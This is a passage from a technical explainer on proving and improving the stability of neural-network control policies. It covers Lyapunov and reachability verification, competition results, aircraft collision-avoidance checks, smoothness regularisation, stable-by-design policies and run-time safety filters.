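If x and y were unrelated, this could be negative, for instance at x = 0 and y = 1. But the neuron's equation gives xy = y², so the drop is really

0.19x² + 0.72y².

Because a sum of squares can't be negative, V falls by at least 19 percent at every step, and the room returns to its target temperature from any starting point.

For larger networks, a computer does the search using sum-of-squares programming. The engineer picks the degree of the polynomial V, and a solver looks for coefficients that make the drop in V equal to a sum of squares plus multiples of the neurons' conditions. This is a semidefinite program, which the solver can handle efficiently if it isn't too big. In Korda's version, V may depend on the neurons' outputs as well as the state, so its formula can change where a neuron switches on. Korda also derives programs that prove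 input-to-state stability or put an upper bound on how much the loop can magnify the energy of a disturbance.

The method only works if the plant is polynomial and the neurons have polynomial descriptions. The common activation function tanh has no such description, so Detailleur and colleagues propose using a similar function, cx/√(1 + c²x²), in new controllers. For existing controllers that use tanh, they suggest enclosing tanh in a narrow band around that function.

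Methods based on quadratic constraints keep less information about each neuron. For a ReLU neuron they might use only

y(z − y) ≥ 0,

which means that the output lies somewhere between 0 and the input. That is enough for the cooler, and the proof then covers every neuron with this property. But it can fail when neurons work together. Suppose that two neurons read the same x and cancel each other, so that u = 0.6y₁ − 0.6y₂ is always zero. A proof that uses only the inequality for each neuron has to allow for y₁ = x and y₂ = 0. For the stable plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), this gives a loop factor of 1.1, and the proof fails.

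A proof also depends on the kind of disturbance it assumes. Wang and colleagues note that earlier work with quadratic constraints assumed a disturbance of limited total energy, which excludes a constant action error that never ends.

Proofs for a limited region contain a trap, which Detailleur and colleagues illustrate with the loop x(t+1) = 2x(t) and the function

V = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5.

V is never negative, and it falls at every step that starts between −0.5 and 0.5. For example, it falls from 3.1 to 2.8 when the state moves from x = 0.25 to x = 0.5. But the state doubles at every step. V has a peak at the target instead of a minimum, so it falls as the state moves away from the target and out of the region. A valid proof also needs an invariant set around the target on which V keeps falling. Detailleur and colleagues start with a small invariant set and alternate between two programs,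 one that enlarges the set and one that also adjusts its shape, without ever shrinking it.

One test of the algorithm used an unstable plant with two state variables and a network with two layers of five neurons, which had learned to copy a predictive controller. No policy can bring this plant back once its second variable reaches 2 or −2, so a proof can cover only a limited region of states. After seven rounds, the certified region was smaller than the one where the predictive controller works, though it also contained some states where that controller has no solution.

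Korda's examples went up to 50 state variables and several hundred neurons, but the 2025 examples by Detailleur and colleagues have only two state variables. The computation grows steeply with the number of neurons because each neuron adds variables for both the current step and the next. With two state variables, one action and 12 neurons, there are 30 variables, and a full polynomial of degree four needs a matrix with 496 rows. With 100 neurons, the matrix has 21,528 rows. Engineers therefore leave out many terms, so they can't find a proof that needs one of the omitted terms.

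### Learning a Lyapunov function and checking it

A Lyapunov function doesn't have to be a polynomial. It can be a second neural network, which the engineer trains and then checks:

1. Train V so that the Lyapunov conditions hold at many sampled states.
2. Divide the region into boxes. For each box, compute guaranteed bounds on V now and V after one step.
3. If the bounds prove that V falls everywhere in the box, the box passes. Otherwise, look for a state in the box where V rises, and split the box if there is none to be found.
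4. Add any such counterexamples to the training data and start again.

In the pole example, V = x² and the policy is u = −0.7x, limited to between −1 and 1. Splitting here means bounding 1.2x and u separately.

| Tilt now | Bounds on next tilt | V now, at least | V next, at most | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.2 to 1.7 | 1 | 2.89 | No |
| 1 to 1.25 | 0.325 to 0.8 | 1 | 0.64 | Yes |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 0.925 | 1.56 | 0.86 | Yes |
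| 1.5 to 2 | 0.8 to 1.4 | 2.25 | 1.96 | Yes |

The large box fails the check even though V falls at every state in it. When the box is split, all the pieces pass. At 5.5 degrees, the check would return a genuine counterexample, because the next tilt is 5.6 degrees. Retraining V can't remove this counterexample, because the pole doesn't recover from there.

Boxes that contain the target never pass this check, however small they are, because V is zero at the target and any looseness in the bounds makes the check fail. A common remedy is to exclude a small neighbourhood of the target from the check and prove stability there using the derivative of the closed-loop dynamics.

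The verifier covers action errors by treating the error as one more input. With errors of up to 0.1, the pole's V still falls whenever the tilt is between 0.2 and 4.5 degrees in either direction. The proof then guarantees only that a pole starting within 4.5 degrees of upright ends up within about 0.2 degrees of it.

The main obstacles are loose bounds and the number of boxes. If each state variable's range is divided into ten parts, four variables give 10,000 boxes and twelve give a trillion. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues found that comparable work with guarantees for unlimited time had only handled networks of up to 30 neurons. Many earlier checks relied on general-purpose logic solvers, which scale badly. The 2026 tool by Li and colleagues connects such control problems to alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier that encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines and carries these bounds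 through the network. The lines preserve part of the connection between the state and the action, which the table's separate bounds lose.

### Pushing sets of states through the loop

Reachability analysis, which doesn't need a Lyapunov function, starts with a set of possible states. It computes a set that contains every action the network could choose from those states, then a set that contains every state the plant could reach next. Repeating this for each step produces a tube around all possible trajectories. If the tube avoids the forbidden states, the loop is safe over the steps it covers.

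Each of these sets is slightly too large, and the excess carries over into the next step. For example, suppose the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), with u = −0.3x, starts between −1 and 1. If the tool bounds the two terms separately, 1.1x lies between −1.1 and 1.1 and u lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so the next state seems to lie between −1.4 and 1.4. After ten steps, the computed set runs from −29 to 29, while the true set runs from −0.11 to 0.11.

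Better tools track how the action depends on the state. If a tool can prove that u is within 0.01 of −0.3x, the computed set shrinks along with the true one and settles at ±0.05. The tool's imprecision then has the same effect as an action error of 0.01, and a loop that contracts quickly keeps both effects small.

A yearly competition compares tools for this task. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, July 2026) describes the eighth edition, in which four tools attempted 12 problems on the same hardware. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove that a controller meets its specification.

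| Problem | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum (less robust controller) | 4 | 1 s | No proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Quadcopter | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
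| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No proof | No result listed | No proof |

The fourth tool, immrax, reported results for fewer problems. It was very fast on some of them, with 0.12 seconds for cruise control.

CROWN-Reach proved the quadcopter's safety by splitting the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach did so only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each direction. The navigation results show that how long a proof takes depends on the network as well as the plant, since CORA needed 412 seconds for one controller and 2 seconds for another with the same layout but different training.

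Tools can also prove that a controller fails, which is often quicker because one bad run is enough. Three tools showed within seven seconds that a controller for an aeroplane model with 12 state variables violates its specification.

Spacecraft docking remained unsolved for another year. Simulated runs looked stable, but the set of reachable states that CORA computed grew out of control over the 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues blame the specification, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other craft. Balancing a pole on a cart was also hard to verify, because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the specification covers 10 seconds, or 500 steps. CORA succeeded only when each starting range was cut to 40 percent of its width.

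The networks had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, making them far smaller than some networks that tools can verify in isolation. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, though JuliaReach had become several times faster on some of them.

These results also provide little evidence about continuing perturbations, because most of the problems vary only the starting state. One problem, a simple car model, adds a disturbance to the acceleration, but the disturbance is at most 0.0001 in size, and JuliaReach treated it as an unknown constant rather than as changing over time.

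### Proofs without a time limit

A cruise controller should be safe however long the trip is, so a five-second tube isn't enough. An invariant set removes the time limit, and the method of Wang and colleagues finds one by guessing bounds and checking that they are consistent:

1. Guess a limit on the network's readings.
2. Use a network verifier to find the largest action for any reading within the limit.
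3. Calculate the largest reading that the plant could produce from such actions and the worst disturbance.
4. If that reading is within the guessed limit, the loop never leaves it.

For example, let the plant be x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) + w(t), where the disturbance |w| is at most 0.1 at every step, and suppose we guess that |x| never exceeds 1. Suppose the verifier proves that |u| is at most 0.4 whenever |x| is at most 1. The plant at most doubles the size of its input, so |x| can reach at most 2 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 1, which confirms the guess. The argument uses only the size of the network's output, so it holds even if the network jumps between actions. On a simulated pole on a cart, the method certified robustness about five times better than an approach based on the Lipschitz constant. Its main weakness is that it ignores the direction of the action, so it treats a correction as if it might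 push the wrong way. Wang and colleagues extend the method to unstable plants.

Teuber and colleagues use a logical proof instead. They write the controller and the plant as a program in differential dynamic logic, which can also describe continuous motion. At first, the program contains a *control envelope* in place of the network. This is a rule that defines the permitted actions in each state. In cruise control, full braking is always permitted, and other accelerations only if they leave enough room to brake later.

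One first proves, with the help of a proof assistant, that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe forever. The method then derives a condition for the network: in every state of the invariant set, the envelope must permit the network's action. The inequality at the start of this section is such a condition for the pole. A network verifier checks the condition, and if it holds throughout the set, the safety proof also applies to the network.

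The condition usually contains curved boundaries, but most verifiers accept only straight ones. The tool by Teuber and colleagues therefore approximates the curves with straight pieces and tests every apparent violation against the exact formula. This removes false alarms, so for ReLU networks the tool always returns either a proof or a real violation of the envelope.

The guarantee covers any variation the envelope proof allows for, such as wind in the airship example. The finite-precision proofs in the previous section extend it to errors in sensing, computing and actuation. However, someone must first find an envelope and prove it safe, and a network can fail the check by choosing a safe action that the envelope excludes.

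### Six of eight collision-avoidance networks

The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 neurons each. They are part of the aircraft collision-avoidance system from the previous section, a neural version of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing. The previous advice determines which network the system uses. The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

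The analysis assumed that the other aircraft flies level. It covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and encounters between 6 and 40 seconds away.

| Previous advice | Result | Hours | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | 0 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
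| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the network advises a pilot to climb and then to descend. This reversal leads to an avoidable near-collision six seconds later.

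The hours for the unsafe networks are the time needed to find every violation. Finding the first one took between 2 and 83 minutes. The number of regions doesn't measure how much of the state space is dangerous, because the regions differ in size.

"Safe" also has a narrow meaning here. When Teuber and colleagues allowed the other aircraft to climb or descend, they found violations in the first two networks as well. They left out cases where the network gives the all-clear.

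The yearly competition includes a similar problem with smaller networks and a much narrower scope. The aircraft starts within a four-foot range of heights, at one of four vertical speeds, and the proof covers ten seconds. Even so, the tools CORA and CROWN-Reach found near-collisions at two of the four speeds when the pilot always responded with medium acceleration, and at three when the pilot responded in the worst permitted way.

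An "unsafe" verdict doesn't tell us how likely a collision is. Katz and colleagues calculate a limit on that probability for a plant with random behaviour. They divide the state space into cells and use a network verifier to find every action that the policy might choose somewhere in each cell. The probability P of eventually reaching a forbidden state from cell c is then

P(c) = max over possible actions a of Σ T(c′ | c, a) P(c′),

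where T is the probability of moving to cell c′ and the sum runs over all the cells. Forbidden cells have P = 1. If one possible action in a cell leads to disaster with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.7, the whole cell counts as 0.7, even if the network chooses the second action only in one corner. The method also assumes that each random outcome leads to the worst cell within reach. Both assumptions push the result up, so the true probability can only be lower. Smaller cells bring the limit closer to it, and Katz and colleagues save computing time by splitting mainly the cells where the network's choice changes.

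### Replacing a predictive controller with a network

An engineer can design a controller that tolerates a certain action error and then train a network to stay within that error, rather than analysing a finished network. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, did this for a predictive controller. At every step, such a controller plans the best sequence of actions over the next few steps and applies only the first. The network replaces this slow planning with one quick calculation.

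Their example is a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables, the concentrations of four substances. The action is the concentration of one ingredient in the feed, which may range from 1.00 to 1.50. Alsmeier and colleagues allowed the network an error of up to 0.05, or 10 percent of that range. They then built this error into the planning by tightening the limits. Planned actions have to stay 0.05 away from the ends of their range, and the state planned n steps ahead has to stay at least

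rₙ = (1.11ⁿ − 1)/(1.11 − 1) × (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.001)

away from its limits. In the last bracket, an action error of 0.05 moves the next state by at most 0.05 × 0.05, and 0.001 covers other disturbances. The factor 1.11 is the most by which the plant can magnify a deviation in one step. This is the geometric series from the second section, but with a factor above one, because the plan doesn't count on later corrections. Nine steps ahead the margin is about 0.05 on each side, which takes up a quarter of the permitted range.

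It remains to guarantee that the network's error never exceeds 0.05, including at states where nobody has tested it. This uses the Lipschitz argument from the second section. If the error is at most 0.01 at every training point, and the Lipschitz constants of the predictive controller and the network are 3.15 and 3.5, then every state must lie within

(0.05 − 0.01)/(3.15 + 3.5) = 0.006

of a training point. Covering the operating region this densely took 6,417,883 points. The training procedure kept the network's Lipschitz constant below 3.5, and the largest error at any training point was 0.0014.

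In 100 simulated runs with 16,000 actions in total, the largest error was 0.00086, and no run violated a limit. The average computing time fell from 20.7 to 0.6 milliseconds.

The theoretical bound on the error is therefore about 58 times the largest error in these runs, because it is calculated using the steepest possible slopes everywhere. This difference matters because the tightened limits restrict the controller and the number of training points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With four variables, halving the spacing between points takes 16 times as many points.

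The proof also depends on numerical estimates, which makes the certificate weaker than it may look. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the predictive controller's Lipschitz constant from its slope at 10,000 points, and a steeper spot between those points would invalidate the calculation. They estimated the plant's constants and the operating region numerically too. The theorem also requires each state to have a nearby training point in the same smooth piece of the predictive controller, which dense coverage alone doesn't ensure. Simulations do agree with the result.

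### What if the plant model is wrong?

All of these proofs are about a model of the system, so they don't guarantee safety when the real system differs from it. For example, the shorter pole from the first section falls under the same network's control, even though the proof for the original pole is still correct.

The proof can account for small modelling errors. The method of Wang and colleagues has a separate term for them, and the earlier example shows how quickly they use up the margin. Let the plant again be x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with |w| at most 0.1 and |u| at most 0.4|x|, and suppose that the model's prediction may also be wrong by some fraction of |x|.

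| Model error | Smallest provable limit on the state |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 5% of the state | 2 |
| 10% of the state | No limit |

An error of 5 percent doubles the limit. At 10 percent the proof fails, because in the worst case the loop no longer contracts.

Other assumptions are easy to overlook because they don't appear as numbers. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its safe range in time, while the fourth, immrax, found a run in which the pendulum arrives too late. The results differed because the three tools assumed that the network updates its action every 0.05 seconds, as the problem specified, and immrax assumed that it updates continuously. The collision-avoidance proofs likewise assume that the other aircraft doesn't change its vertical speed, so they don't cover an intruder that starts to climb.

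If the plant's equations are unknown, Wang and colleagues suggest learning a model from data and setting a generous limit on its error. The proof then holds for every plant that differs from the model by no more than that limit. But the limit is based on a finite number of measurements, and these can miss a rare state where the model's error is larger, just as a finite number of test runs can.

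## How can a policy be trained or built so that perturbations die out?

If a loop magnifies errors, an engineer can change what the policy learns from, as with noisy demonstrations and GIFT, or how often it reads the state, as with action chunks. Smoothness penalties and Lipschitz limits instead impose a condition directly on the policy's output, stable-by-construction policies impose one on the whole loop, and safety filters impose one on the action that reaches the plant.

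### Penalising jumpy actions

Policies trained by reinforcement learning often switch rapidly between extreme actions even when the task doesn't require it. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout et al., 2020) tests several algorithms on a trivial task in which the ideal action is the remaining distance to a goal. The trained policies behaved more like an on-off switch and oscillated around the goal.

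Their remedy, CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), subtracts two penalties from the training objective J:

J − c₁‖π(x(t)) − π(x(t+1))‖ − c₂‖π(x(t)) − π(x̃)‖,

where x̃ is a random state near x(t), about as far away as sensor noise might put it. The c₁ term discourages sudden changes over time, and the c₂ term discourages different actions in nearly identical states.

Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on a real quadrotor. An earlier neural controller, Neuroflight, sent signals so noisy that they could overheat the motors.

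| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amperes) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional (PID) | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 |
| Penalty over time only | 7.82 | 7.59 |
| Penalty between nearby states only | 14.85 | 4.59 |
| CAPS (both penalties) | 9.28 | 4.86 |

Compared with Neuroflight, CAPS cut the current by 79 percent and raised the tracking error by 79 percent. The lower current can't be attributed to the penalties alone, because the CAPS policies also trained on a much simpler reward. All ten CAPS policies were fit to fly, whereas only a handful of Neuroflight's networks were.

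Smoothing the signal after it leaves the network can make control worse. On the trivial task, two ordinary smoothing filters made a well-trained policy overshoot and oscillate, and another caused a complete loss of control. The policy had learned to control the plant without a filter, and it overcompensated when the filter changed how the plant responded.

A strong penalty on action changes can also weaken the feedback. For the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) with u = −kx, the action changes by k|k − 0.1||x| per step, which is 0.06|x| for k = 0.3 and zero for k = 0.1. But at k = 0.1 the state stays constant and never returns to the target, and only the task reward keeps training from choosing that gain.

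*Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that CAPS could make policies too inflexible to follow a moving reference. Its method, Grad-CAPS, penalises zigzags but only slightly penalises an action that rises steadily. In two tracking tests, Grad-CAPS scored −14.3 and −14.2, compared with −18.6 and −20.7 for CAPS (higher is better).

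The choice of nearby states matters too. L2C2 compares the current state with random states around it, drawn from a wider area when the state is changing quickly. In practice, it often did little to smooth the policy. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, traced this to three flaws in the implementation. One was that it averaged the penalty over all sampled states, so the few where the policy's action changed very abruptly hardly counted. Their version gives those states extra weight.

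On a real four-legged robot, the policy trained with the penalty tracked the commanded speed about as well as the policy trained without it, with lower joint speeds and torques. When the commands changed without a pause and the sideways speed doubled, the policy without the penalty fell over, while the one with it kept walking. This comparison comes from a video demonstration, not a measured failure rate. In a simulated running task, where speed is the goal, stronger penalties made the robot move more smoothly but run worse.

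### Limits built into the network

A network's design can enforce smoothness, which a penalty only encourages. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch its input, so each layer, and therefore the whole network, has a Lipschitz constant of at most one. Multiplying the last layer by a chosen number changes the policy's limit from one to that number.

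*Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses a real 100-kilogram humanoid robot to compare this design with two kinds of penalty. One lowers the reward for fast or abrupt movements, and the other penalises the policy's slope during training. The table shows the results for walking forwards.

| Method | Change in torque per step | Squared speed error |
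|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | Vibrated, could not walk | – |
| Penalties in the reward | 13.74 | 0.0181 |
| Penalty on the policy's slope | 16.30 | 0.0155 |
| Spectral normalisation | 7.43 | 0.0315 |

Spectral normalisation gave the smoothest torques here but followed the commanded speed least accurately, as it did in two other walking tests. The joints also moved more slowly with this method, so some of the smoothness may come from slower walking. Each test lasted only five seconds.

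In simulation, the policy without smoothing tracked speed as well as any of the others. Shin and colleagues warn that smoothness measured in simulation didn't reliably predict vibration on the real robot either.

The limit needed careful tuning. A multiplier of 0.2 worked best, while the motion was jittery at 1.0 and the policy failed to learn at 0.1. Shin and colleagues suggest that a very tight limit leaves the policy too little room to explore. The robot also falls without control, and stabilizing an unstable plant requires a controller with some minimum sensitivity.

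Spectral normalisation worked on the humanoid but failed in Barbara and colleagues' Pong experiments when the sensitivity limit was low. Its weakness is that the product of the layers' constants can greatly overstate the network's real sensitivity. Suppose one layer doubles signal A and leaves signal B unchanged, and the next does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together the layers only double each signal. If the design limits the product to 4, this network uses only half of the sensitivity allowed.

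The limit on a network's slope can also vary with the state. LipsNet learns such a limit during training and rescales its output to control its slope. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) tested LipsNet with and without smoothness penalties. The paper's own penalty, ASAP, makes the network predict its next action from the current state and penalises the gap between that prediction and the action it then takes. ASAP also includes the Grad-CAPS penalty on zigzags in the actions.

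The table covers two simulated robots trained with SAC. The roughness score adds up the frequencies in the action signal, weighted by their strength, so a lower score means smoother actions.

| Policy | Hopper return | Hopper roughness | Walker return | Walker roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 3349 | 0.856 | 4476 | 0.823 |
| Plain network with CAPS | 3413 | 0.793 | 4320 | 0.815 |
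| Plain network with ASAP | 3448 | 0.498 | 4665 | 0.578 |
| LipsNet | 2798 | 0.838 | 3942 | 0.915 |
| LipsNet with CAPS | 3096 | 0.650 | 3464 | 0.665 |
| LipsNet with ASAP | 3105 | 0.381 | 4475 | 0.485 |

LipsNet alone was hardly smoother than a plain network on the hopper and was rougher on the walker, and its returns were lower on both. Limiting the slope at each state evidently doesn't stop the action from oscillating as the state changes. Adding a penalty over time, which targets the oscillation directly, made LipsNet much smoother. The returns vary a lot between runs, so small differences in them mean little.

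ASAP also reduced a simulated robot arm's average error in reaching its target from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. In a cube-lifting task, the results became more variable, which Kwak and Hwang attribute to some runs exploring too little to learn the task properly.

Noisy readings can make even a smooth policy's actions fluctuate. *LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines a filter for the readings and a Lipschitz limit in one network. Because the filter is part of the network during training, the policy can learn to work with it. Such designs usually need more computation per action than a plain network, whereas penalties add computation only during training.

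### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training exposes the policy to the most harmful perturbations that a search can find. With R for the return and η(t) for the error added to the reading at step t, the aim is

max over π of (min over η of R), with ‖η(t)‖ ≤ ε at every step.

Training alternates between searching for errors that hurt the current policy and improving the policy on the disturbed runs. If the plant's equations and the reward are known and smooth, gradient descent can search for a whole sequence of errors. Otherwise, as Barbara and colleagues explain, a common shortcut is to find the error that changes the action most at the current step, ignoring its later effects.

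A smoothness penalty can favour the wrong policy. For the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), it favours u = −0.3x over u = −1.1x because the same reading error changes the action less. But a constant error of ε pushes the state 1.5ε off target under the first policy and only 1.1ε under the second (see the earlier table of misreadings). Among all policies u = −kx, k = 1.1 gives the smallest worst-case deviation, so full adversarial training would raise the policy's sensitivity to reading errors, while a smoothness penalty would lower it.

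An adversary that can only alter readings would never reveal the weakness of u = −1.1x, which is that it tolerates no delay.

Adversarial training alone gives no guarantee against attacks that the search didn't find. Each attack it does find shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. Barbara and colleagues note that the policy can still fail under new attacks that differ from those used in training. A Lipschitz limit caps the change in the action, but an upper bound on the harm to the closed loop still requires a proof that includes the plant.

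### Policies that are stable for any weights

Some policies keep the loop stable whatever weights training chooses. The trick is to feed the network the disturbances instead of the state. At each step, the controller uses a model of the plant to predict the next state, then subtracts the prediction from the state it observes:

w(t) = x(t) − f(x(t−1), u(t−1)).

The difference w(t) is the disturbance, such as a gust of wind. A motor error counts too, because the prediction uses the intended action. The network M then chooses the action from the disturbances so far. (The starting state counts as the first disturbance.)

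If the model is exact, the network's actions don't affect its next input. A mistaken action changes the state, but it changes the prediction by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. The design therefore removes the feedback through the network that makes other neural controllers hard to analyse.

Stability then requires only that the plant and the network each have a finite gain. Let γ_F be the gain of the plant and γ_M the gain of the network. If ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the sizes of the whole disturbance and state signals, then

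‖x‖ ≤ γ_F(γ_M + 1)‖w‖.

The disturbance reaches the plant directly, which accounts for the 1, and through the network's actions, which accounts for γ_M. The plant magnifies the total by at most γ_F.

A network can be built so that its gain is finite whatever its weights are. For example, a network might store a single number m and update it by m(t+1) = a·m(t) + w(t), where w(t) is the input. If a could exceed 1, the memory could grow without limit. To prevent this, training adjusts a weight θ and the network computes a = tanh(θ), which always lies between −1 and 1. The memory's gain is then at most 1/(1 − |a|). Larger networks use the same idea with many such memories. Some designs also let the engineer set an upper limit on the gain in advance.

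The plant must already be stable, or a simpler controller must stabilise it. In the earlier example, the linear policy u = −0.3x leaves x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + v(t), where v is the network's output, and this system has a gain of 5. A network that reads the state had to keep its Lipschitz constant below 0.2, but a network that reads the disturbance w can have a gain of 2, which gives ‖x‖ ≤ 15‖w‖. It could even have a gain of 200, since a higher gain weakens the bound but can't destabilise the loop.

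That freedom depends on an accurate model. Suppose the real plant multiplies the state by 0.8 + Δ while the model uses 0.8. The calculated disturbance now contains an extra Δx, so the network's actions affect its readings again. The small-gain argument then requires

5(γ_M + 1)|Δ| < 1.

A network with a gain of 2 tolerates a model error of up to 0.067, but one with a gain of 200 is guaranteed to tolerate only about 0.001, so limiting the gain is still useful in practice.

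A network that sees only disturbances has to work out the state indirectly, which makes learning harder. Cao and Furieri (2025), in *Distributed Control of Network Systems*, use a policy with two parts,

u(t) = |M(w)| × D(x), with |D(x)| ≤ 1.

The stable network M limits the size of the action, and a second network D, which can take the state as a direct input, sets its direction. D can be any network, even a discontinuous one, because it cannot push the action past M's limit. When the disturbances fade, the actions fade too. Cao and Furieri build both networks so that each machine in a group needs information only from nearby machines.

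The stability guarantee for these policies depends on how the size of a signal is measured. If size means total energy, the guarantee doesn't cover constant action errors, which is the same gap as in the energy-based proofs in the previous section. A guarantee based on the signal's largest value does cover them, but it ensures only that the state stays bounded, not that it returns to the target. Neither version ensures that the state avoids a forbidden set.

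### Why replacing a stable policy can be dangerous

Switching between two policies can destabilise a loop even if each policy is stable on its own. Take a plant with two state variables, p(t+1) = u(t) and q(t+1) = v(t), and these two policies:

Policy A: u = 2q, v = 0

Policy B: u = 0, v = 2p

Either policy alone brings the plant to zero in two steps. If the plant starts at p = 0 and q = 1 and the two policies alternate, policy A makes p = 2 and q = 0, policy B makes p = 0 and q = 4, and policy A then makes p = 8 and q = 0. The state doubles at every step because each policy magnifies the variable that the other would have removed next.

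This matters for controllers that keep learning while they operate. Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, published in March 2026, derive a rule for updating the disturbance-reading policies described above. Each new network starts with an empty memory and treats the current state as its first disturbance. The update can therefore add a deviation of up to γ_F(γ_M + 1)|x| to the trajectory. The rule gives update number i a budget rᵢ and allows the update only if

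γ_F(γ_M + 1)|x| ≤ rᵢ.

If γ_M also stays below a fixed limit and the budgets shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, the loop stays stable after any number of updates.

With a plant gain of 5 and a network gain of 2, the left side is 15|x|. Budgets of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on add up to 6, and they allow updates when |x| is at most 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on. There are two ways to apply the rule:

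- **On a schedule.** The controller considers an update every few steps and calculates the highest gain that the current state permits. With a budget of 3, this is 5 at |x| = 0.1. At |x| = 0.7 no gain is low enough, so the old network stays in place.
- **When the state is small enough.** The engineer fixes the gain limit, and the controller waits until |x| falls below the corresponding threshold.

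The new network doesn't have to be optimal. Training can stop early without affecting stability, as long as the network respects the gain limit.

Saccani and colleagues tested the scheduled version in two simulations. In one, two vehicles had to pass through a narrow valley, and the controller considered an update every two steps. Over 50 runs, its average cost was 35.1 percent lower than that of a fixed network trained in advance, and 40.3 percent lower when sudden shocks hit the vehicles. In the other, a vehicle followed a circle while avoiding moving obstacles. The updated controller again had a lower cost than both the fixed network and a planner that recalculated its actions at every step.

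The version of the theorem used in the obstacle test requires the disturbances to have finite total energy. They continued throughout the 300 steps, so Saccani and colleagues assume that they stop when the simulation ends. If they never stopped, the state might not get small enough to satisfy ever tighter thresholds, and updates would cease. The theorem also doesn't rule out a collision, because avoiding obstacles was only part of the cost function.

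### Learning a controller together with its Lyapunov function

A policy that has already been trained may have no Lyapunov function, or the function may be hard to find. If the policy and the function are trained together, each can be adjusted to fit the other. In the pole example, strengthening a weak policy could remove a counterexample at 3 degrees, but not the one at 5.5 degrees.

Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, build several of the required properties into the networks. Their Lyapunov function is

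V(x) = ‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where the target is at x = 0 and the network G can neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than fixed factors. V is therefore zero at the target and positive everywhere else, which rules out the misleading function with a peak at the target described earlier. What remains is to make V fall along every trajectory.

The controller starts with a linear policy that stabilises the plant near the target. A correction acts only where the linear policy doesn't make V fall fast enough. At each sampled state, the training loss measures how much the motion would have to change for V to fall at the required rate. Training adjusts V, the controller and the rate together.

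Near the target, the correction is much smaller than the linear part, so the loop is locally stable for any weights. Farther away, stability isn't guaranteed. The loop is stable from every starting state if the remaining shortfall is smaller than the required rate at every state outside that neighbourhood, but someone has to verify this after training. In two simulated examples, a numerical search found no state at which it was impossible to make V fall, though Pauli and Barreau point out that such a search isn't a proof.

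Their method needs the plant's equations, but the one in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) needs only recorded data and a list of terms that may appear in them, such as x, x³ and sin(x). Hu, Liu and Wang estimate the coefficients from the data, then train and check both networks with the counterexample loop from the previous section, again treating a small ball around the target separately. If the data contain errors of limited size, the conditions must hold for every set of coefficients that fits the data to within those errors. The proof still fails if the list omits a term that matters.

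### Correcting the action at run time

A safety filter leaves the policy as it is and corrects its action just before the plant receives it. For a set S of safe states, it applies the action u that solves

minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² subject to f(x, u) being in S.

If the policy's action keeps the next state in S, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise it picks the closest action that does.

For the pole x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), let S be the tilts from −4 to 4 degrees. At 3.5 degrees, the pole would tilt to 4.2 at the next step without any action, so the action must be −0.2 or lower to keep it in S. The filter lets through a policy output of −0.5 but replaces 0.5 with −0.2. The motor is strong enough to keep the pole in S from any tilt in S. If the boundary were 5.5 degrees, the motor could not always do this, because the pole could pass the point of no return before the filter acted. The designer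 therefore needs a model of the plant and a set that the available actions can keep the system in. Action errors require a margin, as in the proofs described earlier.

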